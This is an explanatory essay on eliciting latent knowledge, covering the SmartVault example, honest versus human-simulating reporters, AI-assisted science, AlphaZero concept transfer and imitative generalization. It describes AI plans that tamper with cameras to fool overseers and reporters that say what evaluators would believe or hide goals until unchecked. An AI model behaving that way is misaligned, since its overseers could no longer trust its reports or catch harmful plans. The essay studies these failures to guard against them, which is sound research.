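# Imitative generalization and AI-assisted human understanding as ways to elicit latent knowledge

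## A predictor that knows more than its overseers

Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of getting a trained AI model to report what it knows about the world, including things its overseers cannot check. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) named the problem and introduced its standard example. It was written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on making AI systems do what people intend. People train a model to answer questions by grading its answers, and they can grade only by what they believe. The model may therefore learn to say what people would believe, even where they are mistaken. One family of proposals tries to solve this by improving people's understanding, for instance with AI assistants that teach them or AIs that argue in front of them.

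"Latent" means hidden from a particular party. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses it to mean hidden from whoever asks the questions. Neptune was latent for every astronomer until September 1846, when Johann Galle pointed a telescope at the place where others had calculated it should be. Something can also be latent when both parties have the same data but only one can interpret it. For example, a drone may stream all its laser-ranging measurements to its operator, but only the drone's software can tell from them what shape the object ahead has.

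### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues describe a building called the SmartVault, which guards a diamond and has many sensors and machines for stopping thieves. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate the machines well enough to stop a sophisticated robbery, so an AI system operates them.

That system is built around a predictor, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions and forecasts what the camera will show next. People judge whether the outcomes in forecast footage are good, and the developers train a second model to imitate those judgments. The system then searches through many action sequences for one whose forecast footage the second model would rate highly. This is useful because nobody has to understand the plan, so the system can find defences too complicated for a person to follow.

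The same search can also find plans that fool the camera. A plan that replaces the diamond with a convincing fake produces footage that looks just as good as footage of a safe diamond. Christiano and colleagues recommend installing more cameras but do not want to depend on them. A sufficiently capable system might defeat all the sensors at once, and they consider it dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the AI that guards it.

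They propose to ask the predictor instead. Suppose it correctly forecasts that the camera will still show a diamond after a theft, because the thief will have tampered with the camera. Something in its computation must track the tampering for the forecast to be right. In this sense, the predictor "knows" about the tampering. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowledge and work with cases where there is little doubt that the predictor knows. If it honestly answered "no" to the question "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", the owner could reject the plan without understanding how the trick worked.

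A second output of the predictor, called the reporter, answers such questions by drawing on the same internal computation that produces the forecasts. The obvious way to train it is to ask only about situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. In these situations, a weak AI operates the vault, any tampering is crude, and people label what happened. The developers then hope the reporter will keep answering honestly when the plans become too clever for people to follow.

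That hope concerns what happens when the source of the questions changes. New questions are IID (independent and identically distributed) if they come from the same source as the training questions, and out of distribution otherwise. Friedl and colleagues give the example of an AI that answers questions about weather reports. Temperatures in the training reports average 10°C with a standard deviation of 5°C, while those in reports from a hotter country average 20°C with a standard deviation of 4°C. In the vault, such a shift is unavoidable because nobody could label the plans that matter most.

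### Two networks and two reporters

To see what the reporter might learn, Christiano and colleagues picture both the predictor and the human as Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables linked by arrows, with a rule for each variable that gives the probability of its values based on the variables pointing to it. Some variables may be coarse (whether the diamond is in the room) and others fine (the voltage on one wire). The predictor is given the early footage and the actions, and works out probabilities for all the other variables, including the later footage. A person who labels a case sees the actions and the whole video, and reasons in the same way, but in a different network.

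Such reasoning multiplies each hypothesis's prior, which is its probability before the data come in, by its likelihood, which is how probable the data would be if the hypothesis were true. Comparing these products gives the relative odds of rival hypotheses after the data come in. Numbers from Christiano and colleagues illustrate how two networks can lead to different conclusions from the same picture. A robber will take the diamond unless the vault stops the theft. The person's network gives a 1% chance that the vault succeeds and a 1% chance that tampering makes the diamond look safe when it is not. Either event would put a diamond on the screen, so the likelihoods are equal, and a person who sees the diamond should think tampering about as likely as a real defence. But the actions include repeated access to one location in the computer's memory, and only the predictor's network includes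 the fact that this can corrupt neighbouring locations and help disable the camera. Given those actions, the predictor puts the chance of tampering at 49% and the chance of a real defence at the same 1%. Once the diamond appears on the screen, it should put the probability of tampering at about 98%.

A reporter could use the predictor's network in two ways. The direct translator works out each variable in the person's network from the variables in the predictor's. Suppose the person thinks of the diamond as "in the vault" or "in the robber's pack", and the predictor tracks what is at every point in space. The translator finds the point that holds the diamond and checks which description fits. It then answers from the translated values, so in the memory example it reports tampering with near certainty.

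The human simulator takes the footage and the actions from the predictor and ignores everything else the predictor inferred. It feeds the footage and actions into a copy of the person's network and reports what the person would conclude, which is an even chance in the memory example.

The table follows the two reporters through four cases, with the question "Is the diamond in the room?"

| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator | Label a person would give |
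|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes it in full view | No | No | No |
| A robber takes it after crude tampering that people recognise | No | No | No |
| A robber takes it after tampering that nobody can detect | No | Yes | Yes, wrongly |

Training data made up of the first three cases cannot distinguish between the two reporters, because both match every label. Which one training produces therefore depends on its inductive bias, the tendency to settle on some solutions rather than others that fit equally well. Christiano and colleagues could find no argument that this bias would favour the translator.

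If even one case of the fourth kind gets into the data, the simulator scores higher than the direct translator instead of tying with it. Suppose one of 10,000 labelled cases fooled the labeller. The direct translator answers that case truthfully, so it matches only 9,999 labels. The simulator reproduces the mistake and matches all 10,000, because it copies exactly how a person looking at footage produced the labels. A strong enough bias towards the translator could still outweigh a few such errors, and Christiano and colleagues mostly assume the labels are correct to concentrate on the tie.

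Friedl and colleagues have since proved that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on the model's behavior is certain to produce an honest model, even if the feedback in training is perfect. A model that predicts what its evaluators will accept can pass every test that an honest model passes. Training might still produce an honest model, but the theorem does not establish how likely that is.

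There is some evidence that today's models contain knowledge that does not appear in their output. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 2022 and 2023 in which researchers found signs in a language model's internal activity of whether a statement was true, in some cases when the model's own text was misleading. The paper concludes that the gap between what models represent and what they report is empirical as well as theoretical. The cited studies bear on whether the knowledge is there, but they do not show that a reporter trained on human labels would become a human simulator.

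### Builder and breaker

Christiano and colleagues test ideas on paper through a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy, and the breaker describes a conceivable world in which it might fail, including how the predictor works inside. The builder then says which reporter the strategy ought to find in that world, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that training could find instead. The builder may object that the story is inconsistent or implausible and ask for more detail. If the objection holds, the breaker needs a new case. Otherwise, the builder needs a new strategy. The first strategy to fail was training on easy questions, because training could find the human simulator instead.

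The breaker has to show that the model understands the question, that its answer is plainly false, and that there is good reason to think the model knows it is false. A case where somebody swaps a diamond for a fake qualifies, but a borderline case, such as one where somebody replaces the diamond's atoms one at a time over many years, does not.

Christiano and colleagues count a strategy as failing if they can conceive of one case in which it would fail, however unlikely. They acknowledge that real neural networks are much messier than Bayes nets, but argue that a predictor could work at least partly like a Bayes net, and that a method that fails in such a simple setting gives little reason for trust in a messier one. They focus on the worst case because a method that works on AI of roughly human ability may soon stop working as AI becomes more capable, with little warning and little time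 to find another. A strategy that fails this standard may still be worth using. If they had to handle a powerful AI at short notice, they would train many different reporters and treat a plan as suspect if any of them reported tampering.

A solution also has to be competitive, meaning that training with it takes little more computation than training the same system without it. The system with a reporter should take about as long to run as the one without, and should do its original job about as well when nobody is asking it questions. Ideally, the extra computation grows more slowly than the computation needed for the system itself. Systems that search for incomprehensible but effective plans may be very profitable, and if the honest version is much more expensive, somebody is likely to deploy the other one. The breaker can therefore also win by showing that a strategy is uncompetitive, for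 example because it produces an honest reporter but takes a thousand times as much computation.

### Constrain the reporter or improve the human

One response to the tie is to penalise the reporter for complexity or computation time, in the hope that simulating a whole person is more complex or takes longer than translating. With a large enough predictor, though, the reverse may be true. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* later described most of the approaches in ARC's 2021 report as ones "we are no longer pursuing". In 2026 Christiano, back at ARC as executive director, set out its current plan in *Returning to ARC*, which is to find mechanistic explanations of why a network behaves as it does and use them to predict how it will behave in new situations. He gives this about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes the researchers' own work obsolete. *Safety from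 Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), which argues that a system can be safe because it is honest, still describes ELK as "not fully resolved".

The other response is to improve the human, so that more of the labels are right where the two reporters disagree. The simplest version needs no AI help. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels what really happened. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of three and exploits one. An observer thinks of three others, finds no sign of them, and concludes that all is well. A reporter that simulates the observer repeats this mistake and contradicts the operator's label, which the direct translator matches.

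The breaker responds with a better simulator, which reasons as well as possible within the human network and so checks for all hundred weaknesses. It fails only when an attack depends on something missing from that network, such as an effect in transistors that no person understands. No human operator would have planned such an attack, so the simulator matches the operator's labels wherever the translator does.

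To label those cases, people must learn things they don't yet know. Two older proposals for training AI assistants could help. In amplification, a person answers hard questions with AI helpers that handle the sub-questions. In debate, AIs argue opposing sides before a weaker judge. Assistants trained this way might speed up science enough for human understanding to keep up with the predictor's. Imitative generalization, a more speculative proposal, searches directly for the change to a person's understanding of the world that would most improve their predictions.

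## Using AI to teach people what the predictor knows

A trusted person who operates the vault and labels the results has little advantage over an ordinary observer, because both have the same concepts. A simulator that reasoned perfectly with those concepts would detect every trick the operator could plan, but this would take far too much computation. The breaker instead proposes a reporter that does the best it can with human concepts. That reporter still misses some of the operator's tricks, but Christiano and colleagues argue that it does so only when the predictor has missed them too. The direct translator is wrong in the same cases, since it can report only what the predictor knows, so none of the operator's labels favours it over this reporter.

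### Assistants that speed up science

To get past this reporter, the operator needs concepts that people do not yet have. Individuals acquire new concepts by reading, studying and thinking through arguments, while humanity as a whole acquires them by making observations, proposing hypotheses and running experiments. Christiano and colleagues call all of this "doing science" and propose to train AI assistants that automate much of it. They assume here that the assistants do their best and describe their results honestly. Whether people could trust such assistants is a separate problem, which amplification and debate are meant to solve.

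Suppose the attack exploits an effect in transistors that no person understands. The assistants study the vault's electronics, discover the effect and explain it to the operator. The operator uses it to corrupt the camera's memory, removes the diamond, and labels the case as a theft. A reporter that reasons as well as possible, but only with the concepts people had before the assistants taught them anything, must base its answer on harmless-looking actions and a diamond on the screen. It answers that the diamond is there, which contradicts the label. The direct translator's answer matches the label, so AI-assisted science defeats the reporter limited to the old concepts.

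The breaker responds with a reporter that also reasons with the new concepts and again matches every label. It goes wrong only when a plan exploits something that the predictor knows but the assistants have not managed to teach.

### When predicting is cheaper than explaining

Such knowledge may exist because the predictor and people learn in different ways. Developers train the predictor by gradient descent. They compare its forecasts with what the camera showed, adjust the network's parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeat this a great many times. Nobody has to understand the adjustments, whereas people extend their knowledge through changes that make sense to them. Christiano and colleagues see no particular reason to expect the two processes to need the same effort to acquire the same knowledge. If gradient descent takes less effort to learn some fact about the vault, the predictor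 may have learned it while the assistants are still far from being able to explain it.

Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. They find it very plausible that training a model to break down and explain why a particular protein folds the way it does would cost significantly more than training a more powerful future version of AlphaFold. The explaining model would have to get the shapes right and also find the reasons and put them in terms a biologist can follow. Biology might then progress mainly by training large networks on data, with people understanding little about the networks except that they predict well. The cost comparison is an intuition, and they give no measurements to support it.

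The argument depends on a limit on computation. Suppose that training the vault's AI without a reporter takes 100 units of computation, and that training assistants able to teach people everything the predictor knows takes 10,000. A developer who could use all 10,000 would have no problem, because a reporter that reasoned with the operator's new concepts would miss only what the predictor also missed. But a solution to ELK has to be competitive, so the assistants might get only 10 units, enough to teach the operator part of what the predictor knows. The bad reporter reasons as well as it can with the best set of human-understandable concepts that this limit allows. As far as the operator and the assistants can tell, it answers every training question correctly, but it still misses a theft that relies on the rest of the predictor's knowledge. The counterexample is therefore compatible with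 the view that people could understand anything the predictor knows if the assistants had enough computation to teach them.

Christiano and colleagues suggest that people might use imitative generalization to adopt the less computationally intensive method themselves. The risk is that the model of the world they find doesn't include diamonds or robbers.

### From possible to likely

Under the worst-case standard, one conceivable failure is enough to reject a strategy. Anyone deciding whether to use AI-assisted science on a real system would also want to know how often it fails, but the argument includes no estimate of that.

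For this approach to fail, the predictor must have learned something that the assistants could not teach within the budget, and the plan must exploit it without leaving any other sign that people would recognise. Training must also have produced the bad reporter, even though the direct translator fits the labels just as well. It is also uncertain which way of learning is more efficient, and Christiano and colleagues allow that science may be better for some kinds of knowledge.

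A small gap in human knowledge can be dangerous when an AI is searching for plans. If fooling the camera through an effect people don't know about is easier than stopping a sophisticated thief, the search may find one of the very few plans that exploit that effect. The risk depends on how hard the system searches and on how much the assistants haven't taught people.

Chess gives some evidence on whether networks have concepts that people lack. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that researchers could accurately predict many human chess concepts from the network's internal activity. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found more mixed results in a different network, which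 has 270 million parameters and plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encode concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy falls to between 50% and 65% in the deeper layers, which drive its superior play. Low accuracy means that the researchers had trouble finding the human concept in those layers, but it doesn't show whether the network has replaced it with something a person could learn.

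### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to find things that AlphaZero knew and people did not, and to teach them to strong players. To choose which layers of the network to search, they ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's and grandmasters' games through it, as they explain in the journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025). In two late layers, the activity on AlphaZero's games varied in more independent directions than the activity on human games, which suggested that those layers might contain concepts missing from human play.

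The network represents each position as a list of numbers in each layer. Schut and colleagues represent a concept as another list of the same length, v. To measure how strongly a position z shows the concept, they multiply the matching entries of v and z and add up the results, which gives the score v·z. They then look at how AlphaZero chooses between plans. Before it moves, it explores many possible continuations, prefers one and rates others as worse. For a preferred line and a worse one, the researchers require

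v·z(preferred) ≥ v·z(worse)

at every step of the two lines. Among the lists that satisfy these conditions, they take the one whose entries have the smallest total size, which tends to leave most entries at zero. For plans that work by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, they reverse the inequality. No human label enters the procedure.

One of the resulting puzzles illustrates such a concept. White is attacking the black king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to c1 and begins to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. This relieves the immediate pressure on Black's king and gives Black plenty of time to respond, but Schut and colleagues report that it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

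The researchers put the candidate concepts through two filters before teaching any to human players, and fewer than 2% passed both. The first filter tested whether a concept was teachable by showing example positions to another AI that had not learned it and measuring whether that AI's play in similar positions improved. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second filter kept only concepts that contained information present in AlphaZero's games and absent from human ones, which removed 27.1% of those remaining.

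Four of the world's top grandmasters first solved some of the puzzles on their own, then studied AlphaZero's moves in those positions, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four agreed with AlphaZero more often on the final puzzles than on the first ones. Schut and colleagues report gains of 42, 25, 16 and 6 percentage points. The smallest gain is about what one more correct answer in sixteen would produce. In the preprint, they write that they "show" that the transfer of knowledge is possible, but in the journal version they write more cautiously that the grandmasters' results "suggest an improvement".

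The caution is reasonable, because the study had no control group that solved the same series of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's moves in between. The grandmasters may have improved through practice, or the new puzzles may have been easier. They may also have noticed that the right answer in this study was often a move that looked unnatural, which would raise their scores even if they hadn't learned any particular concept.

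The filters also limit the conclusion. The grandmasters saw only concepts that an AI had already learned from examples, so their results give little evidence about the rest of AlphaZero's knowledge. Many of the discarded candidates may have been useless patterns, so the 97.6% doesn't measure how much knowledge is unteachable. The novelty filter compares games, and grandmasters may know of a plan that they rarely play, so a concept that passes may not be new to them. The chess study needed only a few concepts that worked, but to protect the vault, people would have to learn every concept that a clever theft might exploit. The researchers could also check the grandmasters' answers against AlphaZero's own moves, and nobody has correct answers to check against for thefts that people cannot detect.

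### Does understanding keep pace?

By 2026, AI was speeding up research. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) asked scientists what had changed. According to Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, the survey covered 637 researchers in the US and the UK. They estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as some stages of research become easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones. Hall makes the same point about laboratory work in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. Codreanu and colleagues also found substantial demand for ways to check AI output.

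These answers support part of the worry about "doing science", which includes experiments as well as ideas. If an assistant proposes an explanation of the transistor effect that has not been tested in a laboratory, it has not yet taught anybody a fact. But scientists can understand a hypothesis and lack the time to test it. The survey also does not compare the resources needed to explain a result with those needed to train a network to predict it, which is the comparison the counterexample is about.

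Mathematicians don't have to wait for laboratory experiments, and their field offers an example of people catching up with a result that an AI found first. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices, or grids of numbers, by the usual method takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed that about n^2.81 operations are enough, and decades of further work lowered the exponent to about 2.371. Maier (2026) recounts in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that OpenAI released an AI-generated proof on 2 October 2026 that the exponent can be as low as 9/4, or 2.25. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, lists the result as formalised by 11 October in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

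The human versions came later that month. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026), published on 22 October, explains the result and extends it from the complex numbers to every field, meaning every number system with the usual rules for adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing. It also proves that no combination of the argument's ingredients can give an exponent below 9/4. *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) followed on 27 October. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026), published on 30 October, gives a self-contained proof and constructs an algorithm, whereas OpenAI's argument had established the exponent without constructing one.

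Pass's method generalises a step in OpenAI's proof. Suppose a computer has to multiply one polynomial A by each of the polynomials P₁, P₂ and so on up to P₍c+1₎. It first forms the c mixtures P₁ − zP₂, P₂ − zP₃ and so on, and multiplies A by each of them. It then shifts the results by suitable powers of z and adds them up, which cancels everything except AP₁ at the low powers of z and −AP₍c+1₎ at the high powers. The computer reads off AP₁ and works back through the mixtures to recover the other products, so it gets c + 1 products from c multiplications. The cancellation also leaves unused powers of z between the two ends, which the computer can use to obtain the middle part of one more product.

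That makes c + 2 outputs from c multiplications, at the price of slightly longer polynomials. By repeating the trick in many variables, Pass can reach any exponent above

(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c).

With c = 10 this is about 2.367, a little below the old record. As c grows, the ratio of the logarithms approaches 3/2, so the whole expression approaches 3/2 × 3/2 = 9/4. The algorithm is far too slow for practical use.

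Few AI-generated proofs get this much attention. OpenAI's October release began with 722 manuscripts on 372 families of problems, and some run to 170 or 200 pages. Xie examined 38 of the families, chosen for their prominence, and used an AI to read each one and pick out up to three new ideas. He reports that one of these, a lemma about logical circuits, led to a further theorem that was not in the original manuscript. *The Hlawka-Schatten inequality* (2026) is a smaller example of an AI helping someone understand an AI's discovery. Its author used ChatGPT-6 Astra to extract the ideas from a proof written in Lean, and the model also found a simpler example than the original.

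Other proofs have not yet had a full human reading. *Kac's Walk on Rotation Matrices Mixes in Θ(n^2) Steps* (2026) presents a proof that a mathematician developed with OpenAI's Codex, with the warning that nobody has yet rederived all of its long arguments line by line. On 24 November, OpenAI released a 111-page proof that no method of multiplying matrices can have an exponent below 9/4, again with a Lean formalisation. Six days later, Maier knew of no public assessment by a specialist. Faisal (2026) writes in a short news report, *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, that two outside mathematicians then noticed that the proof also settles a question about circuits that had been open since the 1970s, which nobody at OpenAI had realised. If so, OpenAI had published a correct proof without knowing one of its most important consequences.

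The faster multiplication method is still an encouraging case. Specialists had been stuck near 2.37 for decades, but within four weeks of seeing a better method, they reworked it, extended it and found its limits. Christiano and colleagues hope that people in the vault example could likewise understand a good model of the world much faster than they could have discovered it. But OpenAI's model wrote its discovery as a proof of a statement mathematicians already understood, and Lean could confirm the proof before any of them had followed it. The predictor's knowledge of a theft is spread through the parameters of a network that outputs only video. Somebody would have to translate that knowledge into claims about diamonds and cameras, and no program like Lean can check whether the translation is right.

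## How imitative generalization works

Imitative generalization searches for an explanation that people can use, and tests each candidate by how well people who assume it is true can predict known data. Nobody then has to work out what a trained network has learned. Christiano (2020) proposed the idea in *Learning the prior*, the year before the SmartVault report. Barnes (2021) gave it its current name and a simpler form in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, based on work with Christiano at OpenAI.

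### The prior inside a neural network

Suppose a dataset D contains questions x with known answers y, and another dataset, D\*, contains questions whose answers nobody knows. In Christiano's example, D contains recent forecasts whose outcomes are known, and D\* contains questions about the future that planners need answered. The usual approach is to train a network on D and run it on D\*.

Many functions fit D about equally well, and the network's inductive bias determines which one training produces. It might be the function with the smallest parameters, the one gradient descent finds most easily, or the one that performs best when developers switch off random parts of the network during training. These tendencies act as a prior, although nobody chose them as a description of the world. Christiano points out that none of them is close to what a person would ideally believe after studying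 D. Networks therefore need more data than they should, and they can generalize from D to D\* in ways no person would endorse.

Christiano regards this as a safety problem too, because a bad prior can favour a good predictor that works in a roundabout way. Suppose a prior favours short programs in a language where every character must be typed ten times. A program that takes 1,000 characters in a sensible language then takes 10,000. But a programmer could first write an interpreter for the sensible language. If the interpreter is 100 characters long before the repetition, it takes 1,000, and the program itself then takes only another 1,000. The roundabout version is a fifth of the length, so the prior favours it. Christiano worries that the simplest good fit to real data may similarly be an agent that reasons with a better prior than the network's own. Such an agent might predict well only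 as a means to some other goal, and might stop once nobody could check its predictions.

A network with no hidden goal could still learn to please people instead of informing them. Christiano imagines a model that predicts what a person called Alice will say. The model may track what Alice is thinking, because this helps it predict her words, but its trainers can check only the words. If they also train it to describe her thoughts, it can score at least as well by working out which answer they would like best as by answering honestly. This is an earlier form of the human simulator. On the AXRP podcast (2021), Barnes added that mistakes in the training data favour such a system over an honest one, as they do in the vault example.

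Christiano's proposal is to let a person's prior, instead of the network's, determine how the system gets from D to D\*.

### From reading everything to reading Z

If D and D\* are both small, this needs no machine learning. A person can read all of D, learn what they can from it, and predict the answer to every question in D\*.

If D\* is large but D is small, the person reads D and answers a random sample of the questions in D\*. Developers train a network to predict those answers and use it to answer the rest. The network only has to generalize from some questions in D\* to others, because the person has already generalized from D to D\*.

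The harder case is a D with billions of examples, when the person has time to read only a few pages. Those pages are the explanation, Z. For the forecasting task, Z might contain rules for extrapolating trends, some background assumptions and estimates of many quantities. A person who cannot study D can still judge how plausible Z is, and can take it on faith while answering one question at a time. Christiano proposes to look for the Z that maximises

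log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z),

where the sum covers every question and answer in D.

Prior(Z) is the human prior, the probability the person gives to Z before seeing how well it fits. P(y | x, Z) is the probability the person gives to the correct answer y when shown only the question x and told to assume Z. The logarithm of 1 is 0, and the logarithms of smaller probabilities are negative, so every correct answer the person wasn't certain of lowers the score. With natural logarithms, a correct answer lowers the score by 0.05 if the person gave it 95%, by 0.69 if they gave it 50%, and by 4.6 if they gave it 1%.

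The formula is Bayes's rule in logarithms. The probability of Z after seeing the data is

P(Z | D) = Prior(Z) × P(D | Z) / P(D).

P(D) is the same for every Z, so it doesn't affect which Z scores highest. The highest-scoring Z is therefore the one the person would find most probable after updating on all of D. This assumes that the answers are independent given Z, so that P(D | Z) is the product of the individual answers' probabilities. If a recession made fifty forecasts wrong at once and Z doesn't mention it, the sum counts that one surprise fifty times.

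In a comment on Barnes's post, the AI researcher David Krueger asked why the developers should not just ask people what they conclude after seeing the data. Barnes replied that the method is for cases where people cannot take in the whole dataset, D. People supply the prior and the judgments about single examples, and machine learning combines them across all of D.

The same division of labour could help with debate. Barnes gave AXRP the example of two debaters who disagree over whether a kind of physics problem is easier to solve with conservation of energy or with forces. Neither has a logical argument, only experience with many past problems. To settle this in the debate, they would have to go back through those problems every time such a question came up. Imitative generalization would go through them once and record the lesson in Z, which the debaters could then cite.

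### Barnes's procedure

A search that tried 10,000 versions of Z on 200 examples would need two million human judgments about the answers alone. Barnes therefore proposes to train models that predict the judgments. The procedure has five steps:

1. People judge how plausible various candidates for Z are, and the developers train a model of the human prior to predict these judgments.
2. People judge how plausible the answer y is to a question x from D if they assume a given Z, and the developers train a model of the human likelihood to predict these judgments too.
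3. The developers use both models to search for the Z with the highest total score.
4. As the search reaches new candidates, people judge some of them and the developers retrain the models.
5. When the search has settled on a best explanation, Z\*, people use it to answer a sample of questions from D\*. The developers train a final model to imitate those answers and use it on the rest of D\*.

People would struggle to give an absolute probability to several pages of text, so Barnes suggests asking them which of two candidates is more plausible and fitting the models to these comparisons. Step 4 must retrain the models because a search for high scores also finds candidates that the models score too highly. Without new human judgments, the search might settle on a text that scores well under the model of the human prior but that any person would reject.

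Charlie Steiner, a commenter on Christiano's essay, asked what would stop the likelihood model from storing facts about the world internally, where nobody could read them. Christiano answered that this model learns to predict what a person would say given Z, whether or not the person is right. If it predicted the correct breed for a dog that a person given Z would not recognise, its training score would fall. Facts learned from D can therefore raise the total only if they are in Z.

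There is some evidence that a model can learn a human prior, at least for very simple concepts. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) describes a system whose hypotheses are phrases in ordinary language, and reports that it came close to human performance once the researchers had fitted its prior to human judgments. They then used the same prior to predict how quickly people would learn new concepts. It correctly predicted that people would learn "majority colour" after two batches of examples, but it predicted four batches for "minority colour", where people needed three. When the concept was an object that was both the largest of all and blue, people and the system both seem to have learned "the largest blue object" instead. A good copy of the human prior will include such errors. The experiment also leaves out an essential part of imitative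 generalization, because people did not use the system's hypotheses to make predictions.

### Huskies on snow

Barnes illustrates the procedure with photographs of dogs. The labellers know what dogs are but cannot tell the breeds apart, and they have no reference books. All the huskies in D are on snow, but some in D\* are on grass. Z is a guidebook for labelling the photos.

One possible guidebook describes a husky as a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf. Under another, the labeller writes "husky" whenever the lower half of the picture is white. Both work on D. A neural network's prior may not favour the first, but a person's does, even if they have never heard of huskies, because breed names normally refer to dogs rather than to the background.

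Suppose D has 200 labelled photos and people consider the wolf-like dog rule 1,000 times as plausible as the snow rule. The natural logarithm of 1,000 is 6.9, so the dog rule starts 6.9 ahead. The table shows what happens if people using either rule give each correct label a probability of 0.95, and what happens if those using the snow rule give 0.99 instead.

| | Wolf-like dog | White lower half |
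|---|---|---|
| Log prior, relative to the snow rule | 6.9 | 0 |
| Log likelihood if both rules give 0.95 | −10.3 | −10.3 |
| **Total** | **−3.4** | **−10.3** |
| Log likelihood if the snow rule gives 0.99 | −10.3 | −2.0 |
| **Total** | **−3.4** | **−2.0** |

When the rules fit equally well, the search selects the sensible guidebook because it has the higher prior. In the other case, the snow rule's likelihood advantage of about 8.2 outweighs its prior disadvantage of 6.9. This could easily happen, since a labeller can see at a glance whether the ground is white but may hesitate over whether a dog looks like a wolf.

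More data of the same kind would make things worse, because the prior counts only once while every extra photo adds about 0.04 to the snow rule's advantage. The snow rule overtakes the dog rule at 168 photos. With 2,000 photos, the dog rule would score higher only if people considered the snow rule nearly 10³⁶ times less plausible.

A better guidebook to fix this might describe the shape of the tail and the markings on the face, so that labellers become as confident about the dog as they were about the snow. It might also explain that huskies are wolf-like dogs and that the people who took these photos found them in snowy places. A labeller could then use the snow as a clue in D and still recognise a husky on grass. If such a guidebook also reaches 0.99, it only has to be more plausible than the snow rule to be preferred, so the result depends on whether the search can find it.

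In the SmartVault, x would be the early footage and a sequence of actions, and y would be the later footage. The camera supplies y, so nobody has to know whether the diamond was really there. A Z that explains how repeated access to one memory location can corrupt its neighbours would help people predict what the camera shows. They could then use the same Z to answer a different kind of question, such as whether the diamond is still in the room. The reporter would learn to imitate their answers. In the earlier memory example, people with this Z would put the probability of tampering at about 98%, as the direct translator does.

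### One best explanation or many?

In the second husky case, the snow rule wins by only 1.3, or odds of 3.8 to 1. Someone who updated correctly on the photos would give the snow rule a probability of 79% and the dog rule 21%. Suppose the next photo shows a wolf-like dog on grass, and the probability of "husky" is 95% under the dog rule and 1% under the snow rule. Weighting the two rules by their probabilities gives about 20%, but people who receive only the winning guidebook will say 1%.

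Taken literally, the objective selects a single hypothesis, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. Barnes told AXRP that this was not the intention and that Z should be the best distribution over hypotheses. Christiano also describes Z as a full distribution. For instance, Z might assign equal probability to every value between 2 and 3 for the average number of people infected by each carrier of a disease. But Christiano also describes the best Z as the set of assumptions and estimates that works best on past data, which is easier to read as a single hypothesis.

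If Z is a distribution, the prior term has to change. Christiano replaces it with a penalty for how far Z has moved from the person's original beliefs. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. Barnes states that the method then gives exactly the result of a correct Bayesian update. In symbols, with h for a single hypothesis, the search maximises

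(average over h in Z of log P(D | h)) − KL(Z, prior),

and the distribution that does best is the Bayesian posterior.

This is exact only if the logarithm is taken before averaging. A person who takes Z as given is more likely to combine its hypotheses into a single probability for each answer, and the logarithm of that probability is a different number. Suppose a coin lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, with both equally likely at first, and 70 of 100 tosses are heads. Bayes's rule makes the 90% hypothesis almost certain. If people combine the probabilities first, the best Z gives that hypothesis a probability of only about 75%, because this mixture predicts 70% heads. The mixture forecasts better because neither hypothesis is right, but a Bayesian who accepted only those two hypotheses would not weight them this way.

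### Why an explanation has to be useful

In a comment on Barnes's post, AI safety researcher Richard Ngo asked how the scheme differs from a simpler one in which developers train an oracle (a model that answers questions) to predict the future and explain its reasoning. The developers would reward correct predictions and penalise explanations that seem suspicious.

Barnes answered that nothing in the simpler scheme ties the explanation to the oracle's reasoning. The oracle could recognise huskies by the snow and write a convincing paragraph about fur and ears. Training would reward both the labels and the explanation, but someone reading the explanation would not learn that the oracle might mislabel a husky on grass. In imitative generalization, people have to make the predictions using Z, so a description of fur and ears scores well only if it helps them label the photos.

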